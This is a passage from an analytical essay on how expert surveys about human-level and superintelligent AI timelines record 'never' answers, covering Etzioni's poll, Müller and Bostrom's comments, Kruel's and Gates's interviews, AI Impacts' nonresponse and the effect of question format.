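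They add that an equally good headline for the same results would have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That figure combines the 7.5% who expected superintelligence within 25 years with the 67.5% (54 fellows) who ticked "more than 25 years". Etzioni instead groups those 54 with the people who said "never".

Both totals count each tick as a firm belief. The invented statistician would have been one of the 54. He gives superintelligence a 33% chance of arriving within 25 years, so he doesn't think it is beyond the horizon, and he puts 32% on never, so he doesn't think it is inevitable either. "Inevitable" is a stronger claim than any answer on Etzioni's form, since a respondent could choose a date while thinking "never" almost as likely as not. Dafoe and Russell offered their headline only to show how easily someone could use the same table to support the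 opposite conclusion. It does show that, but it describes the fellows' beliefs no better than the headline it parodies.

Combining "never" with late dates is reasonable for some purposes. A government deciding what to do in the next five years may not care whether a technology will arrive in 2300 or not at all. Etzioni seems to have had this kind of concern. In the interview with Carmichael, he said it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a timescale of 50 or 100 years or more, so he was not arguing for "never" himself. But readers can't tell from the combined figure how many experts think superintelligence will never come.

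Dafoe and Russell also say that Etzioni's results are entirely consistent with the surveys Bostrom cites. For the late dates, they note that more than half of Bostrom's respondents put even a 50% chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away. They don't compare the "never" answers, which look further apart. 25% of Etzioni's respondents ticked "never", while only 4.1% of Müller and Bostrom's did when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. The two results can still be compatible, because Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which is a further step, and someone could be confident of HLMI but think superintelligence unlikely ever to follow. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median 50% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of HLMI.

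Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016 in a note that the magazine printed below their article. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but maintained that people should judge claims about AI risk by data, which his article had provided. He wrote that "time will tell" about their remaining differences. He did not defend the 92.5% or respond to the alternative headline.

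### The missing 38% in Michie's poll

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports the oldest of these polls. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. Michie published the answers as a graph, from which Müller and Bostrom read five percentages: 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These add up to 62%. At first glance, the other 38% might seem to have meant "never", which would have made it the most popular answer.

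Michie's article mentions no "never" option and doesn't explain a remainder. The most likely explanation is that the figures are numbers of people, not percentages. Percentages don't fit a poll of 67. One person rounds to 1% only if at least 67 people answered, and with exactly 67 answers no option can get 17%, because 11 people would be 16% and 12 would be 18%. As numbers of people, the figures add up to 62, a plausible total for a poll of 67. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents, which is one more than the figures give but far from the 42 or so that a missing 38% would imply. Müller and Bostrom may have misread the graph by a point here or there, which would weaken the argument from rounding, but Grace's count would still suggest that the figures are numbers of people.

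On this reading, at most five people are missing. Some of them may have skipped the question because they thought the answer was "never", but they can't amount to 38%.

Other respondents who thought that machines would never reach adult human intelligence may be among the 25 who chose "more than 50 years". Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, used archives to trace Michie's questionnaire to a small conference at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, in June 1972. Michie gave each participant one copy for the first day and another for the last, and later sent the same survey to the 67 computer scientists. Its scale ran from five to fifty years. Powell describes no box for "never", and Grace also found only five options, so someone who held that view could choose "more than 50 years" or leave the question blank. Michie's respondents apparently could not distinguish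 late dates from "never", as Etzioni's did before he combined the two.

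## What respondents wrote and said in their own words

People who can only tick a box can't explain whether they answered "never" because they think the milestone is impossible, because they think it is centuries away or because they think the question is badly worded. Müller and Bostrom's form, however, had a comment field, and AI Impacts gave some respondents boxes for written comments. Two interviewers, Alexander Kruel and Vael Gates, asked AI researchers about dates and let them answer at length.

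### Seventy comments on Müller and Bostrom's survey

PT-AI published 70 comments, a large number for a survey with 170 responses. Three appear under the name "yes" and one under "if you'd like.", apparently because the form asked whether the organisers could print respondents' names and the website printed the answers to that question in place of the names. If respondents could also refuse publication, other comments may be missing.

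Most of the comments are optimistic or about other topics, such as the dangers of AI or the writer's favourite research method. But 26 contain a reason that could lead someone to answer "never". The table sorts these 26 by their main point.

| Main point of the comment | Comments | What "never" would mean if the writer ticked it for this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machines may not reach the milestone | 9 | Considered never |
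| The definition is unclear or too crude | 6 | Disbelief in the concept |
| The questions or the survey are misguided | 7 | Protest answer |
| The writer has no estimate, or thinks a good one is nearly impossible | 4 | Refusal to guess |
| All | 26 | |

Another reader might sort some of these comments differently. At least five make two of the points. The table leaves out people who only stressed how uncertain the date is, such as Ted Goertzel, who wrote that the timing is very uncertain but that human-level AI will come.

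The table counts the reasons people wrote, not their survey answers. Of the 26 writers, only J. Mark Bishop indicates that he answered "never", and only the roboticist Tijn van der Zant indicates when he expects HLMI. The other 24 do not reveal their answers.

Not everyone who doubted the milestone ticked "never". Nine comments express such doubts, but only seven responses had "never" ticked for the 50% likelihood. So at least two of the nine writers either named a year by which they thought HLMI was at least 50% likely or left the menu for that year blank.

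### Doubts about whether machines will get there

Bishop blames his answer on the question, whose definition, he says, does not specify which professions count. He adds that someone might expect machines to master several narrow jobs by some year without expecting them to master most jobs at the same time. He concludes that this "forces" the answers "never" and "zero" to questions 2 and 3, even from someone who thinks machines might outdo people at, say, piloting military drones.

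This sounds like disbelief in the concept, but Bishop also gives a reason that doesn't depend on wording. He thinks general ability would take more than adding up many narrow systems. It would require an overall understanding that he cannot seriously imagine an algorithm having. He cites Dreyfus and John Searle, two philosophers known for arguing that computers do not understand as people do. He also jokes that a good AI researcher knows all about Tolkien and enjoys heavy metal, to illustrate how skills are connected.

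A clearer definition would therefore probably not change his answer. If Müller and Bostrom had listed 500 professions and set a pass mark for each, he could no longer have complained that the professions were unspecified, but he would still have had his doubt about understanding. He might well give a date for drone pilots, but only because that milestone is much easier. He attributes his "never" to the wording, but it seems mostly to be his considered view.

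Only two responses had "never" ticked in the 10% column. If Bishop ticked "never" in all three columns, as his comment suggests, one of those two responses was his, or both were if Müller and Bostrom counted him in two groups.

C.D. Spyropoulos, who doesn't complain about the wording, expects machines to take over only specific parts of people's jobs, such as recognising pornographic websites or suggesting where to drill for ore. He does not believe that a machine based on digital technology could combine the many abilities people use. But he thinks biological computers might come much closer to acting and thinking like humans, which rather frightens him. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines in general, not just digital ones, so he could consistently have named a late date. His answer would depend on how likely he thought biological computers were, which he doesn't say.

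Others doubt that anyone will want HLMI. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, does not see what incentive people would have to build it with broad powers to act. An anonymous respondent hopes people will give up their dreams of "an army of robot slaves", as most gave up on holidays on the moon. This is a legitimate reason to answer "never" on Müller and Bostrom's form, which asks when HLMI will exist. The AI Impacts form asks only about feasibility, so someone who thinks HLMI is possible but pointless should give a date there.

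Pei Wang, who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), has another reason. He believes researchers can achieve AGI, but he identifies intelligence with general principles such as adaptation. Because a machine's experience would differ greatly from a person's, he expects the two to solve different problems, so AGI would not necessarily match people in most professions. He could therefore be confident about AGI and still answer "never" for HLMI.

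Some doubts concern a harder milestone than the one in the survey. Müller and Bostrom asked only about most professions, but one anonymous respondent lists things that people can do, including scrambling eggs, telling jokes, knitting and putting on a necklace, and finds it hard to imagine machines reaching "all human capability". If this person ticked "never", they may have been answering about that harder milestone.

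Tom Ziemke writes that most of the questionnaire makes sense only to people who believe that HLMI is possible, and that "not all of us do". Besides the milder option he wanted for question 1, he suggests a stronger one for people convinced that HLMI will never be achieved. The three "never" boxes in question 2 already let people show whether they doubt that it will be achieved or are convinced that it won't, but he does not mention this. He may not have seen the boxes as a scale of disbelief, and if he didn't, other respondents probably didn't either.

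He also finds it odd that questions 3 and 4 are meant to make non-believers assume that HLMI will exist, and asks whether this will make their answers hard to interpret. He does not say how he dealt with this himself.

### Complaints about the definition

The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer is not sure what "most human professions" means. He asks whether only performance matters, and what to do about jobs that humans don't do at all. He also points out that people continually create new professions, so the whole range of professions will have changed by the time HLMI arrives, "if ever". He finds it extremely hard to go beyond "mere guessing", especially when the questions are fuzzy.

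A fixed list of the professions that existed in 2012 would have answered much of this, but it would not have given Pfeifer a better basis for his guess. He might have wanted a "don't know" box even with a perfect definition. He reveals neither a date nor a "never", and his "if ever" is consistent with either.

An unclear definition can also make people give earlier dates. One anonymous respondent suspects that HLMI may already exist, depending on how one divides work into professions. Machines have far fewer professions to master if "researcher" counts as one than if it is split into hundreds, such as "nuclear fission researcher". Another respondent thinks that a machine combining several narrow techniques might meet the definition without being generally intelligent, which would make HLMI much easier to achieve than AGI. Bishop concluded from the same definition that a collection of narrow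 systems would not be enough.

Caspar Bowden wonders whether the machine needs a body. He thinks that without one it could be a run-of-the-mill accountant, doctor or lawyer, but not a tennis player.

All six people in this row of the table find the milestone vague, but none calls it incoherent. Several supply their own interpretation and can then name a year.

### Complaints about the survey, and people with no estimate

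Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), thinks the questions wrongly assume that people work without technological help, that HLMI would have a single "impact on humanity" even though different people value different things, and that one can judge this impact without saying what to compare it with. He concludes that the questions "invite us not to think carefully."

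Two of the three objections concern question 4, about whether HLMI would be good or bad. The other, about unaided humans, affects dates. If people use AI at work, a typical human's performance rises as AI improves, and a machine might never catch up with someone who has the same machine to help. An expert who interpreted the question this way could sensibly answer "never". Sutton doesn't draw that conclusion, and nothing in his comment suggests that he chose that answer.

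Van der Zant thinks Müller and Bostrom should have asked what research would make HLMI more likely to help people than to wipe them out, rather than whether and when it will arrive. But he writes in the same comment that he expects HLMI this century, so a critic of the question can still have a date in mind. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies the risks of AI, calls the date "completely irrelevant" because only the impact matters, and adds that HLMI could come in 20 years or in 500.

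Another respondent ends with "Boring questionnaire." None of the seven people who criticised the survey admits to having spoiled their answers. This is weak evidence against protest answers, because people who give them may not admit it. The comment field also let annoyed respondents complain directly, so some who might otherwise have ticked "never" in irritation may have written a critical comment instead.

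The clearest case of someone with no estimate is an anonymous respondent who studies AI to help people improve their own intelligence and wrote, "I have no interest or opinion about the above questions." This person's form is still one of the 170 responses, and they may have left the menus empty, picked years at random or ticked "never".

Mate Toth considers progress in AI non-linear and therefore unpredictable, so he finds the questions "kind of meaningless". Robert Wenzel thinks it nearly impossible to predict when AGI will happen, and has seen no significant progress since the conferences he attended in the 1990s. But he does not rule it out. He suggests that an outsider might create it more or less by accident, and he hopes to see it.

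### Pat Hayes and the meaning of "human-level"

Alexander Kruel emailed a list of questions to AI experts in the early 2010s and published their replies online. He asked by what year they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence", assuming no wars, no disasters and favourable political and economic conditions.

Kruel published one batch of answers from three named people. Brandon Rohrer, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote that he had no defensible or scientific answer to any of the questions, but still guessed 2032, 2052 and 2072. Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, answered 20, 100 and 200 years without comment. In a table of results, without his disclaimer, Rohrer's guesses would look just as solid as Finin's.

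The third, the computer scientist Pat Hayes, considered the question unanswerable. He rejected the idea of "levels" of intelligence because intelligence has too many sides to be measured on a single scale the way sea level is. He thought that artificial systems were already superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, or simply different from humans.

He then said that if "human-level" meant an accurate imitation of a human being, like the computer HAL in the film *2001*, "my answer would be, never". He thought such a machine was probably close to technically impossible and would not be useful, and that humans were not scarce enough to justify manufacturing more at great cost.

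| What "human-level" could mean | Hayes's view | How to classify it |
|---|---|---|
| A point on a single scale of intelligence | The question has no answer | Disbelief in the concept |
| An accurate imitation of a person | Never | Considered never |
| Better than people at a particular task, such as calculation | Machines are already there | A date in the past |

Hayes's answers differ because he interpreted the question differently, not because he became more or less optimistic. If Kruel had used a form with a "never" box, Hayes might have ticked it because of the second reading, and anyone counting ticks would have read this as a forecast that machines will not match human abilities. He could equally have left the question blank because of the first reading.

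Müller and Bostrom's definition might have suited him better, because it asks about professions and avoids the word "level". He expected self-driving cars to drive far better than people do, so he had no general objection to machines doing human work. It is unclear whether he would have named a year for "most professions".

Hayes's other answers also show why a "zero" needs an explanation. Kruel asked how likely a human-level AI was to improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours, days or less than five years. Bishop treated "zero" as a consequence of "never". Hayes answered zero for reasons separate from his rejection of "human-level". He argued that nobody had demonstrated useful self-modification, and that a machine that learns becomes better informed without becoming more intelligent.

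In the same batch, Kruel printed remarks from eleven more experts without their names, because they declined to answer or did not want their answers published. Two raised problems like Hayes's. One expected a series of human-level abilities, some of them already achieved, and no single identifiable event. The other thought that AI had reached human level by some measures and was far from it by others, and predicted that Kruel would find the simple answers "confusing or confused".

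Three others said they lacked expertise or disliked speculating, and one of them said they might be more forthcoming "in private in a bar". That person evidently had some opinion but would not publish it. Another cited an employer's rules. None of the eleven wrote that human-level AI would never come, although the most pessimistic thought the field was stuck until someone comparable to Newton or Einstein made a breakthrough.

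### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and chose the other five on recommendation. The sample therefore depends less on who felt strongly enough to write something, although researchers could still decline the interview. The group was also young, with 38 PhD students and only three full professors.

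Gates described AI systems that might be able to replace all current human jobs, such as an AI chief executive or an AI scientist, and asked interviewees whether this would ever happen and, if so, when. They could say "never" as easily as they could name a date. But Gates first described ten years of progress in AI and invited them to imagine it continuing, which may have made some more likely to say yes.

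Someone other than Gates then did most of the labelling, giving the transcripts tags such as "will happen" and "won't happen". Gates helped and sometimes corrected tags, but did not check every one. One interviewee could receive several tags, including contradictory ones.

The taggers found that 73 of the 97 interviewees (75%) had said at some point that advanced AI would come eventually, and 30 (31%) had said at some point that it wouldn't. Nine had said both, which left 21 who had said only that it wouldn't. These 21 are the 22% in the project's summary who thought humanity would never develop AGI. Including the nine who said both raises the share who answered "never" to 31%.

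In *Interviews*, the most common reason people gave for thinking AGI would never happen was that they couldn't see it arising from current progress in AI. These answers are therefore mostly views about the technology rather than protests or refusals to guess. But the reason supports "not with these methods" better than "never", because a researcher who finds current methods hopeless could still expect better ones in the 2300s. The reason also depends on when the interview took place. Gates's example of recent progress was GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022.

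Nine people said AGI would never arrive but also estimated when it might. Four said it would take more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200 years, and two said less than 50. Gates's team checked four of the nine transcripts and found that the estimate came after the denial, which suggests that those four people had moved away from "never". Nobody reported the order for the other five.

Some of them may have first said "never" to quickly dismiss something that seemed absurdly remote. The four who ended up giving estimates beyond 200 years fit this explanation best, and they resemble the fellow in Etzioni's poll who wanted to say "centuries" but not "never". Others may have changed their minds after hearing a new argument, or changed their answers to be polite to an interviewer who obviously took AGI seriously. In each case, a written survey would probably have recorded "never".

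The team reported two impressions rather than counts. One was that interviewees who hadn't previously thought about AGI were more likely to revise their estimates. An initial "never" from one of them is not a considered answer. The other was that "never" often reflected a deep difference in worldview, which sounds much more like a considered answer.

Firm disbelievers in AGI, who could have best explained "never", had fewer chances to do so in the interviews. Gates was less likely to ask people about working on AI safety if they thought AGI would never happen, to avoid frustrating them. Gates also tended not to ask whether people had changed their minds if a change seemed very unlikely.

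### The AI Impacts comment boxes

In 2016, AI Impacts showed its box about interpreting the HLMI question to one tenth of respondents and asked another tenth which considerations were important in their answers. The second question could be more useful here, because someone who typed "never" could have explained why. The interpretation box appeared again in AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire.

The published results do not include the comments in these boxes. AI Impacts' report on the 2016 survey gives only the numerical answers to the HLMI question, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) does the same for the later survey. AI Impacts' FAQ on its methods mentions written answers only in passing, for example to note that some people wrote about dangers other than extinction.

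The organisation has also categorised 74 people's written answers to a 2016 question about what they thought were the most important misunderstandings of AI research. One person did the sorting and another checked it. Thirteen respondents (18%) thought that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress. We can't tell from this whether any of the thirteen expected AGI never to arrive.

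Grace and colleagues have released anonymised data from their surveys. If the files include the comments, anyone could look for respondents who typed "never" and explained why. They would find very few, because hardly anyone typed "never" about HLMI in 2023.

We can estimate roughly how many people answered "never" from the published averages. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and gave the mean number of years for each probability. For a 90% chance of HLMI, the mean was about 457,000 years, although the median was only 50, because "never" was counted as 100,000,000 years. About 860 people answered in this format, half of the 1,714 asked about HLMI, so each "never" adds about 116,000 years to the mean (100,000,000 / 860). Dividing 457,000 by 116,000 gives 3.9, or about four people.

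The mean was 41 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 1,310 years for a 50% chance. A single "never" would have pushed the 50% mean above 100,000 years, so the data contained none. One respondent who typed a million years would account for most of the 1,310, and that person may have meant much the same as "never".

The calculation assumes that Adamczewski used the data after Grace and colleagues had edited it, as the very large means strongly suggest. It misses people who expressed disbelief by leaving the fields blank, and the half of respondents who answered in the fixed-years format.

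The same survey asked other people about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. About 390 answered in the format that asked for years. Judging from the means, about two of them entered "never" for a 10% chance, three for 50% and four for 90%. That is still only about 1%, but unlike for HLMI, a few did enter "never" for 50%.

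If AI Impacts again showed the comment box about interpretation to one respondent in ten, there is a 66% chance (0.9^4) that none of the four people who typed "never" about HLMI saw it. So publishing every comment would probably not reveal what they meant.

### From examples to shares

One clear comment is enough to show that at least one respondent used "never" in a given sense. Hayes answered "never" on one reading of "human-level" and called the question unanswerable on another, so the same person can give a considered "never" and also reject the concept. The respondent with "no interest or opinion" shows that some people fill in surveys without having an estimate.

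Comments are much worse evidence of how common each meaning is. Seven respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey ticked "never" for the 50% probability, and Bishop's comment is the only one that plausibly explains any of those answers. Even if his "never" was a considered answer, anywhere from none to all of the other six could have been too.

The people who write comments also differ from those who don't. Satisfied respondents have little reason to comment, but the same is true of those who ticked "never" because they were bored. Doubts or complaints appear in 26 of the 70 published comments, or 37%. Across all 170 responses, the share could be anywhere from about 15%, if none of the other 100 respondents had any, to 74%, if all of them did.

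Asking everyone who answers "never" to explain why would avoid relying on people who choose to write. With 200 explanations, researchers could estimate the share of considered "never" answers to within about seven percentage points. At the rate of four "never" answers in 860, AI Impacts would need about 43,000 people to answer the version of its HLMI question that asks for years to collect 200 explanations. Müller and Bostrom's form received a "never" in 28 of 170 responses, so about 1,200 responses would be enough at that rate, although most of the explanations would come from people who answered "never" only for the 90% probability.

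## Experts who declined to answer

When Tom Dietterich commented on Müller and Bostrom's survey, he doubted that anyone would have a reason to build HLMI with broad powers to act. About ten years later, AI Impacts invited him to take its 2023 survey. He declined after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He may have had the same doubts both times, but only the first survey includes an answer from him.

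The same objection can lead one expert to tick "never" and another to delete the invitation, so the number of "never" answers depends partly on how many objectors the organisers persuade to reply. The published dates depend less on this. If one more person had ticked all three "never" boxes on Müller and Bostrom's form, the number of "never" answers at the 10% level would have risen from two to three, but the median years would not have changed, because they exclude "never" answers.

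### Dreyfus and the plea to take part

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to Hubert Dreyfus because he had given a keynote talk at the PT-AI conference. He replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He added that even drawing up such a questionnaire was biased and a waste of time, and that talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided and ignored "the failure of all work in AI". Müller and Bostrom quote him with his permission and call the reply characteristic.

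If Dreyfus had answered "never" because he thought the survey biased, that would have been a protest answer. His remark about failure is a view of the technology, and it could have supported a considered "never". But he rejected *imminent* superintelligence, and someone who rejects that could still have picked the year 2500 from a menu that ran to 5000. None of the survey's questions described superintelligence as imminent, so he may have been reacting to the request itself, which mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on the subject. We therefore can't infer from his reasons how he would have answered.

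Müller and Bostrom expected people like him not to reply. In their letter to the most cited authors, they warned that the survey would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody replied, so they pleaded with people who thought the exercise "futile or misguided" to respond too.

A plea like this probably leads some people who would otherwise have declined the survey to answer "never" in protest, because it is the closest option to "no". But not every objector will do this. Tijn van der Zant thought the survey asked the wrong question and still expected HLMI this century. Others may object to a survey and also sincerely believe that HLMI will never come.

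Müller and Bostrom don't describe sending a letter without the plea, so their results can't show how many people it persuaded to respond or what those people ticked. If it persuaded ten of the 28 who ticked "never" at 90%, the figure without them would be 18 out of 160, or 11% instead of 16.5%. An organiser could measure the effect by leaving the plea out of a random half of the letters and comparing the "never" answers from the two halves. Any extra "never" answers could still be sincere, so the organiser would also have to ask for reasons.

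Persuading objectors to answer does not always improve a survey, because some may answer "never" in protest, and in the results that looks exactly like a forecast. Dreyfus's refusal appears in no table of results, but nobody can mistake it for a forecast.

### Twenty-eight people who got a second request

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who think HLMI is unlikely or a confused idea would be less willing to respond. To check, they randomly picked 28 non-respondents, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the TOP100 group, and pressed them by personal email, explaining that an answer would help to measure bias. They left out the AGI group because they thought it already leaned towards expecting HLMI, and the Greek association because they had reached its members through a mailing list and could not tell who had replied.

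Three people answered, one from PT-AI and two from the TOP100. The chapter reports only how far their dates differed from those of their groups, but adding these differences to the group figures gives the approximate years.

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI group, median | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| The late reply from PT-AI | 2031 | 2083 or 2103 | 2245 or 2249 |
| TOP100 group, median | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
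| The two late replies from the TOP100, combined | 2015 | 2025 | 2030 |

Two cells each contain two years because the difference from the group's mean and the difference from its median give different years. They should give the same year, so one of the published figures is presumably wrong.

Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect HLMI later, but they warn that the sample is very small. The two TOP100 replies fit this conclusion well, while the PT-AI reply fits less well. It was earlier than the group's mean, but a few very remote dates had pulled that mean far above the median. This person expected HLMI 8, 55 and 169 years later than the median, which better represents a typical member.

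The check was also badly suited to finding "never" answers, because it compared dates and a person who ticks "never" gives no date. All three people apparently named years, but that rules out little. If half of all non-respondents would have ticked "never" at 90%, three people drawn at random from them would still all have named a year one time in eight (0.5³). By the usual 5% standard, three such replies exclude only shares above about 63%. The three were also not a random draw, because 25 of the 28 ignored the second request too, and someone with Dreyfus's opinion of the survey would probably have been among them.

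Only a large difference between respondents and non-respondents would change the overall result, though. About 379 of the 549 people invited did not respond. If they had been three times as likely as respondents to tick "never" at the 50% level, the share for everyone invited would have been about 10%, compared with the published 4.1%.

### Who turned down AI Impacts

Müller and Bostrom had pleaded with experts to respond. AI Impacts instead offered $50 for taking part in its 2023 survey, after a pilot in which people offered the money responded at a substantially higher rate. It also kept the invitation vague, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Grace and colleagues report how many people reached each stage of the survey.

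| Stage | People | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Had a working email address | 18,459 | 100% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 14% |

Most of the nonresponse came from the more than 15,000 people who never opened the survey. Another 492 opened it but answered no questions.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, probably belongs to the larger group. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. That reason is unrelated to HLMI, and if most people who ignored the invitation had similar reasons, their absence would hardly affect the share of "never" answers. Mitchell does suspect that their absence skews the sample towards junior researchers, who get less email, and towards people keen to have their say.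 She also criticised AI Impacts for not inviting authors from the main AI ethics conferences, who therefore had no chance to answer "never" or to refuse.

Dietterich said he declined because the survey asked many of its questions from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and because some told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher takes for granted. Tom Ziemke made the same complaint about Müller and Bostrom's form but still submitted his answers. In the survey Dietterich declined, the assumption applies to questions about what happens after HLMI, not to the question about its date, so he could have typed "never" there and skipped the rest, though whether he would have is unknown.

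Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction and didn't make clear what the AI could do or when it would arrive. His answers are presumably still in the data, with nothing to show that he objected to the questions.

### AI Impacts' reply on participation bias

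In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace accepts that some people decline because of their opinions but doubts that many do. The invitation was vague, so most people had little to object to. Those who opened the survey could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and only the third mentioned extinction. Grace argues that if objections to the questions had kept many people away, many of those who started should have left when they reached the questions, but about 95% finished.

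This is good evidence that few people found the questions intolerable. It is weaker evidence about people who objected but wanted the $50, since they had a reason to enter something anyway. It also doesn't cover people who refused because they recognised the organisers. Grace tried different logos and affiliations in 2022 and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

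AI Impacts, which announced the results of its 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gave non-respondents a link for explaining why they had declined. The FAQ includes only twelve people's reasons. Two of them declined because they expected such research to increase pressure to slow AI down, or to draw more attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Neither reason implies that HLMI will never come, and someone who opposes slowing AI down may expect HLMI soon.

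From this tiny poll, Grace estimates that something like 10% of non-respondents declined for reasons of opinion. She thinks this figure is probably too high and would have a small effect on the results even if it were right. That seems correct for the median date, but the relative effect on the share answering "never" could be large because so few respondents gave that answer. In 2023, 10% of non-respondents was about 1,570 people. If every one of them would have typed "never" for a 90% chance of HLMI, the share across everyone invited would have been about 9%, almost twenty times the roughly 0.5% among those who answered in years. That is an extreme assumption, and even then only a small minority would have answered "never".

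Other differences between respondents and non-respondents would bias the results in different directions. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier, so their under-representation made the survey's dates later. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field, but cites AI Impacts for this and adds no measurement of its own.

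### Questions that respondents skipped

Survey participants can skip individual questions, though few did in 2023, when the average answer rate was 96%. AI Impacts reports that the most-skipped question, about how many years it would take before machines could do the job of "AI researcher", had an answer rate of 90%.

The respondents knew this job better than any other in the survey. Perhaps that made them more aware of how little they could say about its future, and they left the fields blank because they didn't want to guess. Some may have thought "never" but had no box for it. Or they may have been tired of repetitive questions about occupations. AI Impacts offers no explanation. The 10% who skipped comes to about 40 people, based on the number who answered the related question about full automation of labour in years. Only about four people typed "never" for a 90% chance of full automation,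 so the blanks that meant "never" could outnumber the typed answers even if they were a small share of all the blanks.

Excluding incomplete answers could also remove some experts' disbelief from the results. Of 17,793 answers across all the milestone questions, Grace and colleagues excluded 568 because they were incomplete and 95 because they contained no numerical year. Someone who gave HLMI a 70% chance of ever existing would have no year to enter for 90% and might leave that field blank. The analysis would then drop all three of their answers, but it would keep those of someone with the same beliefs who typed "never" in that field. Most of the 568 may be careless, but they far outnumber the few "never" answers about HLMI and full automation.

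### Whether to ask researchers for forecasts at all

Some critics object to asking researchers for dates or probabilities at all. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that surveys asking for predictions "mask the uncertainty and diversity" normal in science. The University College London team also objects that AI Impacts treated its respondents as having privileged knowledge of the future. The team draws on research in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people one step removed. If this is true of AI, surveys ask for numbers from the people most likely to feel unable to give them, and some of their "never" answers will be refusals to guess.

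In its own survey in June and July 2024, the team instead asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. It also asked about benefits, regulation and whether AGI is inevitable. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam explains that the value of the answers lay "not in their predictive power" but in what they showed about how researchers currently perceive risk.

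O'Donovan and colleagues avoided asking for forecasts, but their response rate was still low. They emailed 99,516 authors and analysed 4,260 responses. They report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which matches the number analysed. AI Impacts' own survey had a 15% response rate, but this doesn't show that researchers prefer forecasting questions, because O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and used a different mailing list. They acknowledge that people interested in such a survey are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

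Their criticism is partly right. The AI Impacts form gave respondents no way to say that they had no estimate of when HLMI would arrive, and a headline such as "50% by 2047" hides how widely the answers varied. But respondents could express uncertainty by giving dates far apart for a 10% and a 90% chance, and Grace and colleagues publish a sample of individual forecasts and stress how much those forecasts differ. Asking about worries can't replace asking for probabilities. A researcher who worries most about misinformation may still think that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and the open question would record only the worry about misinformation.

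O'Donovan and colleagues refer their readers to Grace's FAQ as an interesting response. One of her reasons for asking researchers is that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Researchers' guesses show that this claim is false, even if the guesses are poor forecasts. Grace and Karanam both value the answers as evidence of what researchers currently think.

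Dietterich would rather see money go to research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit, because he doubts that most respondents do this before they answer. Grace also regards the survey's numbers as rough estimates and thinks the best response to them is often more dedicated analysis of the problems they point to.

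## How wording and answer options change who says "never"

Experts have to fit their views into a survey's answer format, and AI Impacts has measured how much that format matters. In its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, it randomly assigned some respondents to the fixed-probabilities format, in which they supply years, and the others to the fixed-years format, in which they supply percentages. Because the assignment was random, a large and repeated difference between the groups must come from the format.

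### The same milestone in years and in percentages

In 2016, the median respondent among those who supplied years thought there was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years. Among those who supplied percentages, the median estimate for the same date was 30%.

| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Years ahead | Median probability, people who supplied years | Median probability, people who supplied percentages |
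|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do a truck driver's job | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| A retail salesperson's job | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| A surgeon's job | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| An AI researcher's job | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| Every occupation | 50 | 10% | 3% |

People who gave percentages were more doubtful in every row. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, the 875 people who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the 837 who gave percentages put it 34 years away.

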